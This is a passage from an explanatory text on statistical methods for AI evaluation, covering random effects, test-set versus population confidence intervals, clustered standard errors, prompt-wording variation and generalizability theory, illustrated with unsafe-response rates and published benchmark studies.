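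Evaluators can often reduce the error that comes from the choice of requests by sending the same requests to an assistant under both system prompts being compared. Suppose the unsafe-response rate varies across requests with a standard deviation of 20 points under either prompt, while the difference between the two prompts varies across requests with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the evaluator uses a separate set of 200 requests for each prompt, the choice of requests contributes 20 × √(2/200), or 2 points, to the standard error of the comparison. If both prompts get the same 200 requests, it contributes 5/√200, or about 0.35 points. An analysis that treats only the repeated runs as random would omit even this smaller contribution, but the omission would hardly matter if the prompts differed by several points.

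This protection applies only to comparisons. The claim that an assistant responds unsafely to 10% of harmful requests involves only one condition, so the effect of an unusually provocative request cannot cancel out.

### One video and 2,000 participants

Yarkoni's main example is a replication of a 1990 experiment by Schooler and Engstler-Schooler. Participants watched a video of a crime, then either described the perpetrator's appearance or named as many countries and capitals as they could. Those who had described the perpetrator were later worse at picking out the face, an effect the experimenters called verbal overshadowing.

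In 2014, Alogna and colleagues repeated the experiment at 31 sites with over 2,000 participants. Because of a timing error, they ran two versions. They reported a "robust" effect when the task came 20 minutes after the video, and a markedly weaker one when it came immediately after. But every site showed the same video, with the same perpetrator and the same set of wrong faces in the line-up. Yarkoni argues that, strictly, the experiment shows only that describing this one face makes it harder to pick out of this one line-up. The effect might disappear or reverse with another video.

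To find out how much this matters, he took the publicly available data from the more successful version and fitted a model of whether each participant answered correctly:

y_ps = β₀ + β₁X_ps + u₀_s + u₁_sX_ps + u₂X_ps + e_ps

Here y_ps is participant p's answer at site s, and X_ps marks which of the two tasks the participant did. β₁ is the average effect of the task. Each site has its own baseline (u₀_s) and its own departure from the average effect (u₁_s), and e_ps is the remaining error. The unusual term is u₂, the difference between the effect for this video and the average effect over all the videos the experimenters might have used.

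No amount of data from one video can separate u₂ from β₁, because both multiply the same X. A difference of 10 percentage points between the groups could be due entirely to verbal overshadowing, entirely to the video, or to any mixture of the two. The variance of u₂ can't be estimated either. Yarkoni therefore chose values for it and used a Bayesian analysis, which can combine an assumed distribution for one quantity with data on the others. The assumption widens the interval for β₁ to allow for videos that weren't used, but doesn't change what the data show about this one.

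With the variance of u₂ set to zero, the analysis reproduced the published effect. With it set to 0.05, the 95% interval included effects in the opposite direction. The variance between sites, which could be estimated because there were 31 of them, was 0.075, and he thinks it quite unlikely that the effect varies less between videos than between sites. He then let u₂ stand for every factor the experiment had held constant, including the instructions and the details of the task, and set its variance to about 0.5, the size of the residual error within sites. This gave an interval from −0.8 to 0.91, almost the whole possible range.

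He prints these numbers as variances, but the 0.5 is probably a standard deviation. Scores of 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, and their standard deviation is close to 0.5 when about half the answers are correct. If the other two numbers are also standard deviations, the result stops being secure once the effect typically differs by 5 percentage points from one video to another. Assuming that much variation seems modest, and the comparison with the sites supports it, although nobody measured the variation between videos.

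The assumption of 0.5 is much harder to defend, though Yarkoni calls it arguably still fairly conservative. The residual error measures how much single right-or-wrong answers vary, not how far an average effect would move under a new video or new instructions. Even if 0.5 is read as a standard deviation, it implies that the effect would exceed 100 percentage points in one direction or the other in about 5% of versions of the experiment, which is impossible. The argument would be stronger if it relied on the smaller figure.

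Evaluators could use the same method when a factor has only one tested level. They can't estimate the missing variance, but they can report how large it would have to be to change a decision. Suppose a company will release an assistant only if the upper end of the 95% interval is below 12%. An evaluation with 10,000 requests and one set of instructions gives 10%, with a reported standard error of 0.3 points. The assistant passes if the standard deviation between instructions is less than about 1 point, since 1.96 × √(0.3² + 0.98²) is about 2 points, the gap between 10% and 12%. Someone who knows how much results usually vary between instructions can then judge whether a standard deviation that small is believable.

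### Lakens's objection

Lakens, who reviewed Yarkoni's paper for the journal, denied that psychologists generalise from their data in the way the argument supposes. He said they begin with a hypothesis, such as that cleanliness makes people's moral judgments less severe, and derive a prediction from it. If the prediction succeeds, the data corroborate the hypothesis, but psychologists did not infer it from the data, because it came first. Lakens cited the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that observations can never establish a theory as true, or even as probable. If this is right, psychologists make no inference from tested stimuli to untested ones, and the argument does not apply to them.

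Yarkoni answered in *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)* (2020). He accepts that a failed prediction can count against a theory by strict logic, although another assumption behind the prediction may be wrong instead. But psychologists mostly report successful predictions, and it is logically invalid to conclude that a theory is true because its prediction succeeded. He compares this inference to arguing that God loves us all because the sky is blue.

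Making the argument probabilistic can repair it. If the result would be unlikely unless the theory were true, and the result occurred, then the theory is probably true. Yarkoni regards this as a sensible way to test hypotheses, but it requires that the result be unlikely if the theory is false. If the choice of stimuli alone can produce a significant difference 60% of the time, the result isn't unlikely. So a researcher who tests a theory this way still has to consider how much the untested levels might differ, and Yarkoni's reply succeeds on this point.

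Lakens and colleagues (2022) make a later, stronger version of the objection in *There is no generalizability crisis*, one of 38 published commentaries on Yarkoni's article. They argue that nobody can define the full set of ways to test a psychological concept, and that a concept can't be reduced to the ways of testing it. Another commentary, by Bear and Phillips, argued that random effects won't solve the problem of generalisability. The objection from Lakens and colleagues applies to safety evaluation when the claim concerns a trait such as honesty, which is more than an average over some list of tests. It has less force against a claim about how often an assistant will respond unsafely next month, because that rate is an average over real conversations, even if no one can list them in advance.

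Falsification works for some safety claims. If a developer says that no prompt can make a model explain how to build a certain weapon, one successful prompt refutes the claim, no matter how the evaluator found it or how unusual it is. The evaluator doesn't need random effects or a standard error to reach that conclusion. Failing to find such a prompt in 10,000 attempts proves much less, because an untested prompt might still succeed.

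### GPT-4 and the mangoes

Ball and colleagues at Microsoft Research applied the idea of the fixed-effect fallacy to language models, using very simple tasks. In one, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a list that randomly repeated two words, such as "mango" and "peach", and asked how many times the first word appeared. They changed one detail at a time. One variation replaced the words with "airedale" and "aspidistra". Another raised the average share of mangoes from 50% to 70%. A third kept the original lists but put the question after the list instead of before it. They tested the original task and the three variations at five list lengths, with 500 freshly generated lists for each combination, for a total of 10,000 queries.

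| List length | Original | Different words | 70% mangoes | Question after the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 91.2% | 70.2% | 96.6% |
| 15 | 61.2% | 53.6% | 31.8% | 88.6% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 29.6% | 30.8% | 76.2% |
| 30 | 12.4% | 7.4% | 19.0% | 43.6% |
| 40 | 12.6% | 7.6% | 17.6% | 21.0% |

The table gives the percentage of correct counts. For the original question and 20-word lists, the ordinary margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.482 × 0.518 / 500), or about 4.4 points. Moving the question to the end raised accuracy by 28 points. A chi-squared test, which compares the numbers of right and wrong answers in two conditions, gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹ for that difference. The change in wording had a significant effect at all five lengths, and all five effects would remain significant after correcting for the experiment's 15 comparisons. New words made a significant difference at every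 length except 10.

The ordinary formula treats the choice of list as the only source of variation. Ball and colleagues therefore describe its result as a lower bound on the margin of error, and add that the true margin could be as wide as 30 points. Two wordings are far too few to estimate how much wordings vary. But if their standard deviation were 20 points, roughly what these two suggest at a length of 20, an ordinary 95% interval from 500 lists would contain the average over wordings only about 17% of the time.

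No simple correction would have fixed the results, because the same change could raise accuracy in one condition and lower it in another. A higher share of mangoes lowered accuracy on lists of up to 20 words but raised it on lists of 30 and 40. On lists of 11 numbers, attaching a person's name to each number raised GPT-4's accuracy at finding the median from 68.4% to 89.6%, but lowered its accuracy at sorting the list from 94.9% to 52.0%. GPT-4 was also right 80% of the time when it multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit one, but 69% of the time when the two-digit number came first.

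Not all the effects carried over to other models either. Ball and colleagues repeated the counting task with GPT-3.5 and two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and again found significant differences in most comparisons. But moving the question to the end of the list made no significant difference to GPT-3.5 at lengths of 15 and 30, although it had helped GPT-4 at every length.

Some of these variations arguably changed the task itself. Sorting two-digit whole numbers may be easier than sorting long decimals, and an evaluator could reasonably treat them as different kinds of item. Moving the question from the start to the end most clearly left the task unchanged, because both versions ask for the same thing. The experimenters also chose every variation by hand, so although the experiment shows that GPT-4's accuracy can depend heavily on wording, it does not measure how much a typical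 change of wording affects accuracy.

The percentages don't show how well current systems count, because GPT-4 is an old model and the experimenters asked for short, direct answers without step-by-step reasoning. The tasks were also unrelated to safety. Ball and colleagues allow that the problem may be larger, smaller or negligible on other tasks, but argue that anyone who wants to ignore it should first show by experiment that it is small. They warn against relying on intuition about people, since a change that makes no difference to a person counting mangoes may make a large difference to a language model.

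## Generalising to unseen prompts

An evaluator who has tested 200 requests can use the variation among them to estimate how much a new request might differ. The evaluator had to assume a value for the missing variance with a single video or a single set of instructions, but doesn't have to here. The effect of rephrasing a request is harder to estimate, because each request in the running example has only one wording and the data therefore contain no direct information about it.

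### Two standard errors from the same responses

Suppose request i has probability p_i of getting an unsafe response, and separate runs are independent. Test-set performance is the average of p_i over the 200 requests. Population performance, μ, is the average of p_i over all the requests that the 200 represent. Miller calls this wider collection a super-population and imagines it as infinite and unseen.

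Two variances determine how precisely the evaluator knows each average. The between-item variance, B, is the variance of p_i across requests. The within-item variance, W, measures how much individual verdicts on the same request vary. A verdict that is 1 with probability p_i and 0 otherwise has variance p_i(1 − p_i), and W is the average of this over requests.

1. With R runs of each request, the observed rate for a request misses p_i by a chance error. The variance of that error is W/R on average.
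2. Averaging over n requests divides the variance by n, which leaves W/(nR). A claim about these requests alone has no other source of error.
3. For a claim about the population, the p_i are themselves random draws. The mean of n such draws has a variance of B/n.
4. The two errors are independent, so their variances add.

The standard errors are therefore

- √(W/(nR)) for test-set performance
- √(B/n + W/(nR)) for population performance.

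In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) derive the population formula for scores of 0 and 1, and show that B and W must then add up to μ(1 − μ), which is 0.09 for a rate of 10%. Suppose B is 0.06 and W is 0.03 in the running example. An assistant that failed seven times in ten on 29 of the requests and never on the other 171 would have roughly these values.

With n = 200 and R = 10, the standard error is √(0.03/2,000), or 0.39 percentage points, for the test set and √(0.06/200 + 0.03/2,000), or 1.77 points, for the population. The assistant's estimated rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of 9.2% to 10.8% for the requests in the test set and 6.5% to 13.5% for the population of requests like them.

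An analyst can calculate the wider interval without separating B from W. The 200 observed rates have a variance of B + W/R, or 0.063, and the square root of 0.063/200 gives the same standard error of 1.77 points. Miller recommends this calculation. The narrower interval requires an estimate of W, so it needs at least two runs of each request. Treating all 2,000 verdicts as independent gives an interval of plus or minus 1.3 points, which is too wide for the test set and too narrow for the population.

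### More runs or more requests

The table shows the two 95% intervals, in percentage points, for several ways of spending an evaluation budget, with B and W as before.

| Requests | Runs of each | Responses | Test-set interval | Population interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | ± 2.4 | ± 4.2 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | ± 0.8 | ± 3.5 |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | ± 0.2 | ± 3.4 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | ± 0.8 | ± 1.3 |

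Going from ten runs per request to a hundred requires 18,000 more responses and narrows the population interval by less than 0.1 points. If the evaluator instead collects the original 2,000 responses from 2,000 different requests, the interval shrinks to plus or minus 1.3 points. With one run per request, however, the evaluator can't distinguish a request that always fails from one that failed by chance. Using 1,000 requests with two runs each gives plus or minus 1.7 points and still allows an estimate of W.

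Miller's rule is to add runs until W/R is much smaller than B. The number of runs this takes depends on the evaluation. In Miller's example, the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Unlimited runs would therefore remove two thirds of the variance, compared with one third in the running example.

Miller advises against removing W by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model give its most probable answer every time. In an idealised true-or-false test with evenly spread probabilities, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every other becomes 0. W disappears, but B triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs cannot reduce B. The average may also change. An assistant that failed seven times in ten on 29 requests might now fail every time on all 29, which would raise its overall failure rate from 10% to about 14%. Zhang and colleagues observed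 a shift of this sort in Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 29.0% of 756 reasoning questions correctly when they averaged 50 sampled answers to each, but 24.8% when the model always took the most probable next token.

Zhang and colleagues also published enough detail for a rough check on whether runs are independent. For Qwen 2.5 7B on the 1,319 maths problems of the GSM8K benchmark, the formula implies a gap of about 2.3 points between the best and worst of 50 runs, which matches the reported gap of 2.3. For Llama 3.1 8B it implies about 3 points, but the reported gap was 18.6. Chance in individual answers can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Something probably affected whole runs, such as a software fault or a change in how the software read the answers. An error shared by a whole run does not average out over the requests, so even the test-set interval of 0.8 points would not account for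 it.

### NIST's comparison of 22 models

Keller and colleagues estimated both test-set and population performance for 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test). On GPQA-Diamond, the two accuracy estimates for each model were similar, but the intervals were wider for the population. The researchers also tried the usual shortcut of dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, which gave a valid interval for the population but an unnecessarily wide one for the test set.

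The difference in width can change the result of a comparison. Suppose a second assistant gives unsafe responses 12% of the time on the same 200 requests, again with ten runs of each. If its B is also 0.06, its W is 0.12 × 0.88 − 0.06, or about 0.046. On the test set, the standard error of the difference is √((0.03 + 0.046)/2,000), or 0.6 points. The 2-point gap is more than three times that, so the second assistant almost certainly does worse on these requests.

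To generalise to the population of requests, the analyst also has to allow for some requests suiting one assistant better than the other. If the two sets of probabilities have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between them varies across requests with a variance of 0.06. The standard error becomes √(0.06/200 + 0.076/2,000), or 1.8 points, and the gap is no longer significant. A different sample of 200 requests could easily put the second assistant ahead.

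A developer can use the test-set comparison to check whether an update has made the assistant worse on a fixed set of known problems. A customer choosing between the two assistants needs the population comparison, because the customer's users will send requests that aren't in the test set.

B and W are also informative separately. NIST gives an example from two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One task had word problems about small tables, and the other asked whether arguments were logically valid. The models were more consistent on each table question, but their performance varied more from question to question. For right-or-wrong scores with the same average, B and W add up to the same total, so a higher B means a lower W. In a safety evaluation, a high B points to particular requests that the developer could fix, while a high W means that a user may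 get an unsafe response just by trying again.

### A mixed model for yes-or-no scores

NIST's report also recommends a more elaborate method, the generalised linear mixed model. For yes-or-no scores, it usually takes the form of a logistic regression with random effects. Its logit link means that the model adds up effects on the scale of log-odds instead of probabilities. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has −2.2 and 1% has −4.6. The simplest version for one assistant is

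log(p_i / (1 − p_i)) = β + u_i, with u_i ~ N(0, τ²)

Here β is the log-odds of an unsafe response for an average request, u_i is the difference between request i's log-odds and β, and τ is the standard deviation of those differences. If the evaluation includes several models, each can have its own β.

β is easy to misread. Suppose there are two requests, with probabilities of 1% and 50%. The average probability is 25.5%, but the average log-odds is −2.3, which converts to a probability of 9.1%. A request with average log-odds is therefore much safer than requests are on average, because the conversion compresses large differences in log-odds into small differences in probability near zero.

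The gap is far larger in the running example. For the model to reproduce a rate of 10% with B = 0.06, β has to be about −7.5 and τ about 5.6. The average request then has a 0.06% chance of an unsafe response, although 10% of all responses are unsafe. An analyst who converted β to a probability and reported it as the unsafe-response rate would understate the rate by a factor of almost 180. To estimate population performance, the analyst has to convert the log-odds to a probability for every value of u_i and average the results.

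The same caution applies to odds ratios. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used generalised linear mixed models to analyse safety benchmarks including SafetyBench and BBQ, gave each prompt its own baseline, and reported effects on yes-or-no outcomes as odds ratios. With these baselines, an odds ratio of 2 means that a condition doubles the odds for any given prompt. With the values of β and τ in the running example, doubling the odds for every request raises the overall rate from 10% to only about 12%, because most requests stay close to 0% or 100%. Doubling the overall odds would raise it to 18%. Separate baselines for prompts, like the separate baselines for models in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, don't show whether the effect of a condition differs from one prompt to another.

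The mixed model's assumptions can give it narrower intervals than plain averaging. NIST reports that, in both real and simulated data, a well-specified mixed model gave similar but more precise estimates of population accuracy. Averaging makes no assumption about how the probabilities are distributed, while the mixed model describes the whole distribution with two numbers, β and τ, so there is less to estimate.

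The statistical model also estimates the difficulty of each question. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models tested, while the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the models' results. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the labels are inaccurate even for people. Either explanation gives evaluators reason to doubt their intuition when sorting harmful requests into "easy" and "hard".

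The assumptions may be false, especially the normal distribution of u_i. The assistant that fails seven times in ten on 29 requests and never on the rest has only two failure rates. A normal distribution with the same average and B would imply that it fails more than nine times in ten on about 4% of requests, but there are no such requests. NIST notes that mixed models provide some ways to check their assumptions, and comparing the result with a plain average is an easy further check.

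Plain averaging is probably good enough for estimating one assistant's average rate. A mixed model becomes more useful when several factors vary and the data are patchy. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fitted a mixed model to 29,923 results from 54 AI models on 1,117 tasks. Many model-task combinations had few or no results, and the method estimates sparse combinations partly from the rest of the data, through the shrinkage described earlier.

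### Requests that come in groups

Evaluators rarely write 200 unrelated requests. They often think of a scenario, such as a user who wants to get into someone else's email, and write several requests about it. If the assistant fails on one of them, it will probably fail on the others. The 200 requests are then not independent draws, so the formula with B/n makes the interval too narrow.

Miller's correction, the clustered standard error, adds a term for items in the same group:

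clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, s_i is the score on item i and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every pair of different items from the same group, counted in both orders. If items in the same group tend to score above or below the average together, the products of their deviations are usually positive and the standard error grows. If they are no more alike than any other items, the products cancel out and the standard error stays the same. With groups of equal size m and a correlation of ρ between scores in the same group, the correction multiplies the standard error by about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

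Suppose the evaluator wrote the 200 requests as five variations on each of 40 scenarios. If ρ is 0.5, the multiplier is √3 and the population interval widens from 3.5 points to 6.0. If ρ is 1, five variations on a scenario provide no more information than one, and the interval widens to 7.8 points, the same as for 40 independent requests.

The correction can be large. Using Anthropic models, Miller found that clustered standard errors were 3.05 times the ordinary ones on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, where each maths problem appears in several languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. A threefold increase means DROP's 9,622 questions provide about as much information about unseen passages as 1,000 independent questions would.

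Some tests of dangerous capabilities have the same structure. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes TroubleshootingBench, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. Experts wrote three questions about each of 52 procedures, for 156 in all. GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of the model, scored one percentage point above the earlier model o3, a difference of fewer than two questions. If questions about the same procedure tend to get similar results, the evidence for a real difference is weaker still.

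Whether the groups count as sampled depends on the claim. With ρ at 0.5, half the variance in the request rates lies between the 40 scenarios and half within them. The interval is plus or minus 2.5 points for a claim about new requests in the same 40 scenarios, because the scenarios are fixed, and plus or minus 6.0 points for a claim about new scenarios. The same question arises one level up in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, where the 1,117 tasks are nested in nine benchmarks, so a conclusion about agents' performance on other benchmarks rests on a sample of nine.

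### Intervals that count only reruns

Some published confidence intervals don't account for the choice of test problems. For its tests of dangerous capabilities in GPT-5, OpenAI calculated intervals by repeatedly resampling the model's attempts at each problem while keeping the problems the same. It warned that this method captures only the randomness in repeated attempts and "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". The introduction to the equivalent tests in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (2026) omits this warning.

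An interval of this kind is reasonable for performance on the test set. In the running example, it would be 10% plus or minus 0.8 points. But it would contain the true rate for all requests like these only about a third of the time.

OpenAI added that the problem is worst when a pass rate is near 0% or 100% and there are few attempts. Resampling can only reproduce results that have already occurred. If a model fails all 16 attempts at a problem, every resample also contains 16 failures, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 16 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 17% at the usual 95% level. This mattered in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to take over accounts in a small simulated network. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent had failed all 16 attempts in earlier testing, but when OpenAI gave it 30 attempts for the GPT-5 system card, it succeeded once.

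Messing found rerun-only intervals in several other places, including MLE-bench and PaperBench, which test models on machine-learning research, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents at a computer's command line. SWE-bench and Tau-bench, two other tests of agents, reported no interval. The intervals on Terminal-Bench's leaderboard describe only how much results vary when models repeat its 89 tasks, and they separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing reanalysed the results to allow also for the choice of tasks and differences between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. This overlap is a reason for caution in applying the leaderboard's order to command-line work in general, though it doesn't prove that any two models are equal.

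Formulas that account for the choice of items still assume that the evaluator drew them at random. OpenAI built the main safety benchmarks in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) from deliberately difficult cases, so even a correct population interval would describe such cases rather than ordinary traffic.

### Wording as a second factor

In the running example, each request came in only one wording, so the between-item variance includes variation in wording as well as content. The interval therefore needs no adjustment for a claim about new requests in new words. The 3.5 points already cover both sources of variation, provided that the evaluator's phrasing varies as much as users' does.

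To find out whether content or phrasing is responsible for a failure, the evaluator needs to treat wording as a separate factor. Suppose that 0.045 of B comes from the content of the requests and 0.015 from their wording. If the evaluator writes a second wording of every request and runs each version five times, the variance of the average is

0.045/200 + 0.015/400 + 0.03/2,000

The interval narrows only from 3.5 points to 3.3. Writing 200 new requests instead, also with five runs of each, would narrow it to 2.5. A second wording is therefore useful mainly for diagnosis, so that the developer can see whether a failure persists when someone rephrases the request.

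To generalise beyond one shared set of instructions, the evaluator has to test several, because the effect of a shared set doesn't average out over the requests, as the earlier coverage figures showed. Testing every item under every set soon takes a lot of computation. PromptEval, a method Polo and colleagues introduced in 2024, reduces this by testing only some combinations of item and prompt template, then using a statistical model to estimate accuracy under all the templates. It produces a distribution of accuracies instead of a single score.

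### When two wordings are equivalent

An evaluator must decide which wordings belong in a population before treating them as draws from it. A rewording that changes the question is a new item. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) accept a change to a prompt if it leaves the correct answer the same and removes nothing a model needs to find that answer. They therefore accept typos and odd spacing, extra characters at the start or end of a prompt, additions such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and paraphrases.

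A language model judged whether the altered prompts met the standard, using 100 examples of each type of change in each benchmark. Three experts also labelled 35 examples of each of the riskiest changes, such as deleting or merging words. The altered prompt kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of cases.

Messing's criteria are stricter about what surrounds a question. Two prompts count as versions of each other only if they share the same task or marking scheme, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. A prompt that adds a request for step-by-step reasoning would fail this test even if the correct answer stayed the same, so an evaluator should treat it as a separate condition.

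Neither set of criteria applies directly to harmful requests, which have no correct answer in the ordinary sense. The closest equivalent is that the rewording should not change what a safe response would be. Adding a typo easily meets this criterion, but adding a persona often doesn't. For example, a question about the lethal dose of a drug may deserve one answer if the user claims to be a nurse and another if the user has just described a quarrel with a relative, though neither detail would change the answer to a maths problem. Some rewordings are designed to get past a refusal, and it makes more sense to count those as attacks. Evaluators should write down the rule before seeing any results, so that they aren't tempted to decide afterwards that the wordings with awkward results were never equivalent.

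### How much wording changes the result

Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each type of change, they recorded the drop in accuracy from the original prompts to the worst-scoring version. The table gives the average drop across the six benchmarks, in per cent, for four of the models.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Extra characters | Added context | Paraphrase |
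|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

A single change altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases. GPT-5 ran at its minimal reasoning setting and might have performed better with more reasoning.

These drops are for the worst version of each type, and the worst result tends to get worse as evaluators try more versions. They help estimate how badly a model might do, but they overstate how much accuracy typically varies between wordings. The small effect of paraphrasing may instead be an underestimate. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model may standardise the language and so make the questions easier. Similarly, an evaluator who uses a model to rewrite harmful requests could end up with 20 tidy wordings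 that resemble each other more than they resemble what users would type.

Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in right and wrong answers into variance between items and variance across versions of the same item. For some models, the within-item variance was as much as half the total. They ran each version only once, so the within-item variance also includes random variation between runs, and they describe it as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

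Messing's estimate for MMLU, one of the same six benchmarks, is very different. The experiment gave 200 questions to three models in four wordings, and average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. Everything related to wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance. Refitting the model with a logit link raised this to 6.1%, still far below half.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Messing compared four sensible sets of instructions, not typos and stray characters, and the two studies tested different models. Romanou and colleagues also reported percentages of the variance of single answers, while Messing reported percentages of the variance of the overall average after testing four wordings. If half the variance of single answers lies within items, and a change of wording is as likely to correct an answer as to spoil it, then averaging each item over four wordings divides the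 within-item variance by four. It then makes up only a fifth of the variance of the average.

The share of variance due to wording also depends on the number of questions. Four accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% suggest a standard deviation of very roughly 0.7 percentage points between wordings. In an evaluation with a single wording, this variation would account for about 7% of the variance of the average with 200 questions, but almost 80% with 10,000, because adding questions reduces only the rest of the variance. A small share in a pilot study therefore does not show that one wording is enough for a much larger evaluation.

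Messing also tried a fifth wording, which omitted the instruction to answer with a letter. As a result, the models often began a longer answer and ran out of space before giving a letter. Messing excluded this wording because it broke the rule about answer format. Including it and marking the unfinished answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance related to wording from 2.7% to 70%.

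The exclusion was right for a claim about what the models know, since an unfinished answer is little evidence of that. For a claim about a product whose users write their own prompts and whose responses have a length limit, the unfinished answers would be failures, and leaving them out would make the product look more reliable than it is. In a safety evaluation, unfinished responses could instead improve the results. A judge may mark a response as safe if the length limit cuts it off before the dangerous part, and a wording that invites long introductions will then appear to make the assistant safer. An evaluator should therefore read some of the responses to any wording with an unusual result before deciding whether it belongs with the others.

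## Measuring how much each factor contributes

An evaluator with a limited budget has to decide whether to add requests, wordings, judges or runs. The best choice depends on how much each factor affects the result and on the size of the evaluation. The wording of MMLU, for example, hardly matters with 200 items but can be the most important factor with 10,000. Generalizability theory is a method from educational testing for measuring each factor's contribution separately and using these measurements to predict the error of evaluations that nobody has run yet.

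### Essays and raters

Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam set out generalizability theory in a 1972 monograph, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, and Brennan (2001) wrote a textbook on it. The theory divides the error in a score among its sources, whereas classical test theory splits a score into a true score and a single random error.

Brennan (2025), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, a teaching text first published in 1992, explains the method with an invented writing test. Every person writes an essay on every topic, and every rater marks every essay. A first study, called a generalizability study or G study, estimates how much each factor and each combination of factors contributes to the variance of a single mark:

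| Source | Variance component |
|---|---|
| Person | 0.25 |
| Topic | 0.06 |
| Rater | 0.02 |
| Person and topic | 0.15 |
| Person and rater | 0.04 |
| Topic and rater | 0.00 |
| Everything else | 0.12 |

The 0.06 for topics means some topics are harder than others for everyone. The 0.15 for the interaction of person and topic means a topic that suits one writer may not suit another.

A decision study, or D study, then projects the error of a proposed test by dividing each variance component by the number of levels the test would average over. With three topics and two raters, the error variance of a person's average mark is 0.06/3 + 0.02/2 + 0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6, which comes to 0.12 and gives a standard error of 0.35. If the claim covers only those three topics, the topic and person-by-topic terms drop out, leaving an error variance of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.22.

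Collecting more marks per person doesn't always make the results more precise. In another example, from Brennan's *Generalizability Theory and Performance Assessment*, five tasks with three raters give each person 15 marks and an error variance of 0.13. Ten tasks with one rater give ten marks and an error variance of 0.08. The second design is more precise because raters barely differed in that assessment, while people's results varied a great deal from task to task.

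### Which terms more items cannot reduce

The same method works for an unsafe-response rate. Suppose an evaluator sends N items in each of V wordings, once each, and M judges score every response. Because items and wordings are crossed, a wording here is something that all the requests can share, such as the instructions or formatting around them. If items, wordings and judges are all random, the variance of the average rate is

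σ_i²/N + σ_w²/V + σ_j²/M + σ_iw²/(NV) + σ_ij²/(NM) + σ_wj²/(VM) + σ_e²/(NVM)

The first three terms come from differences between items, between wordings and between judges, and the next three come from interactions. For example, σ_ij² is large if judges disagree about which responses are unsafe, even if they all mark the same share as unsafe. The last term covers everything else that varies between single verdicts. With only one run, an analyst can't separate chance variation between runs from the interaction of item and wording, so σ_iw² includes both.

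Three terms, σ_w²/V, σ_j²/M and σ_wj²/(VM), don't contain N. Adding items doesn't change them, because every new item uses the same wordings and judges. If the only judge is unusually strict, adding items won't average out that strictness. Disagreements about individual responses do average out over many items if they go in both directions.

Suppose the running example has one run per item, standard deviations of 3 percentage points between wordings and 4 between judges, and no interactions. Using the earlier values of B and W, the 200 items contribute 3 squared percentage points to the variance and the single runs contribute 1.5. The wording contributes 9 and the judge 16. The standard error is √29.5, or 5.4 points, compared with 2.1 points if the evaluator ignores the choice of wording and judge.

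| Design | Responses | Verdicts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items, one wording, one judge | 200 | 200 | 5.4 points |
| 400 items, one wording, one judge | 400 | 400 | 5.2 points |
| 200 items, three wordings, one judge | 600 | 600 | 4.7 points |
| 200 items, one wording, three judges | 200 | 600 | 4.3 points |
| 200 items, three wordings, three judges | 600 | 1,800 | 3.4 points |
| 200 items shared out among three wordings and three judges | 200 | 200 | 3.6 points |

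Doubling the items barely reduces the standard error, which would still be 5 points with an unlimited number of items. Using three wordings and three judges reduces it to 3.4. The design in the last row is the most efficient. It assigns each request one wording and one judge, with about 22 requests for each of the nine combinations, so it needs the same number of verdicts as the original design and is almost as precise as the one with 1,800.

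In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) tested this way of sharing out judges. Five models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, and also judged the answers. Each model had a budget of five verdicts per question. When one judge gave every verdict, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of repetitions. This fell to 27% when all five judges scored the same response, and to 20% when the judges took turns, each scoring a fresh response.

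If evaluators share out the judges so that each response gets only one verdict, they can't tell a strict judge from a bad response in any particular case, or measure how often judges disagree about the same response. Brennan recommends a fully crossed first study with many levels of each factor, because evaluators can use its results to project almost any later design. A safety evaluator could follow this advice by running a small crossed pilot, and could then share out the wordings and judges in the main evaluation.

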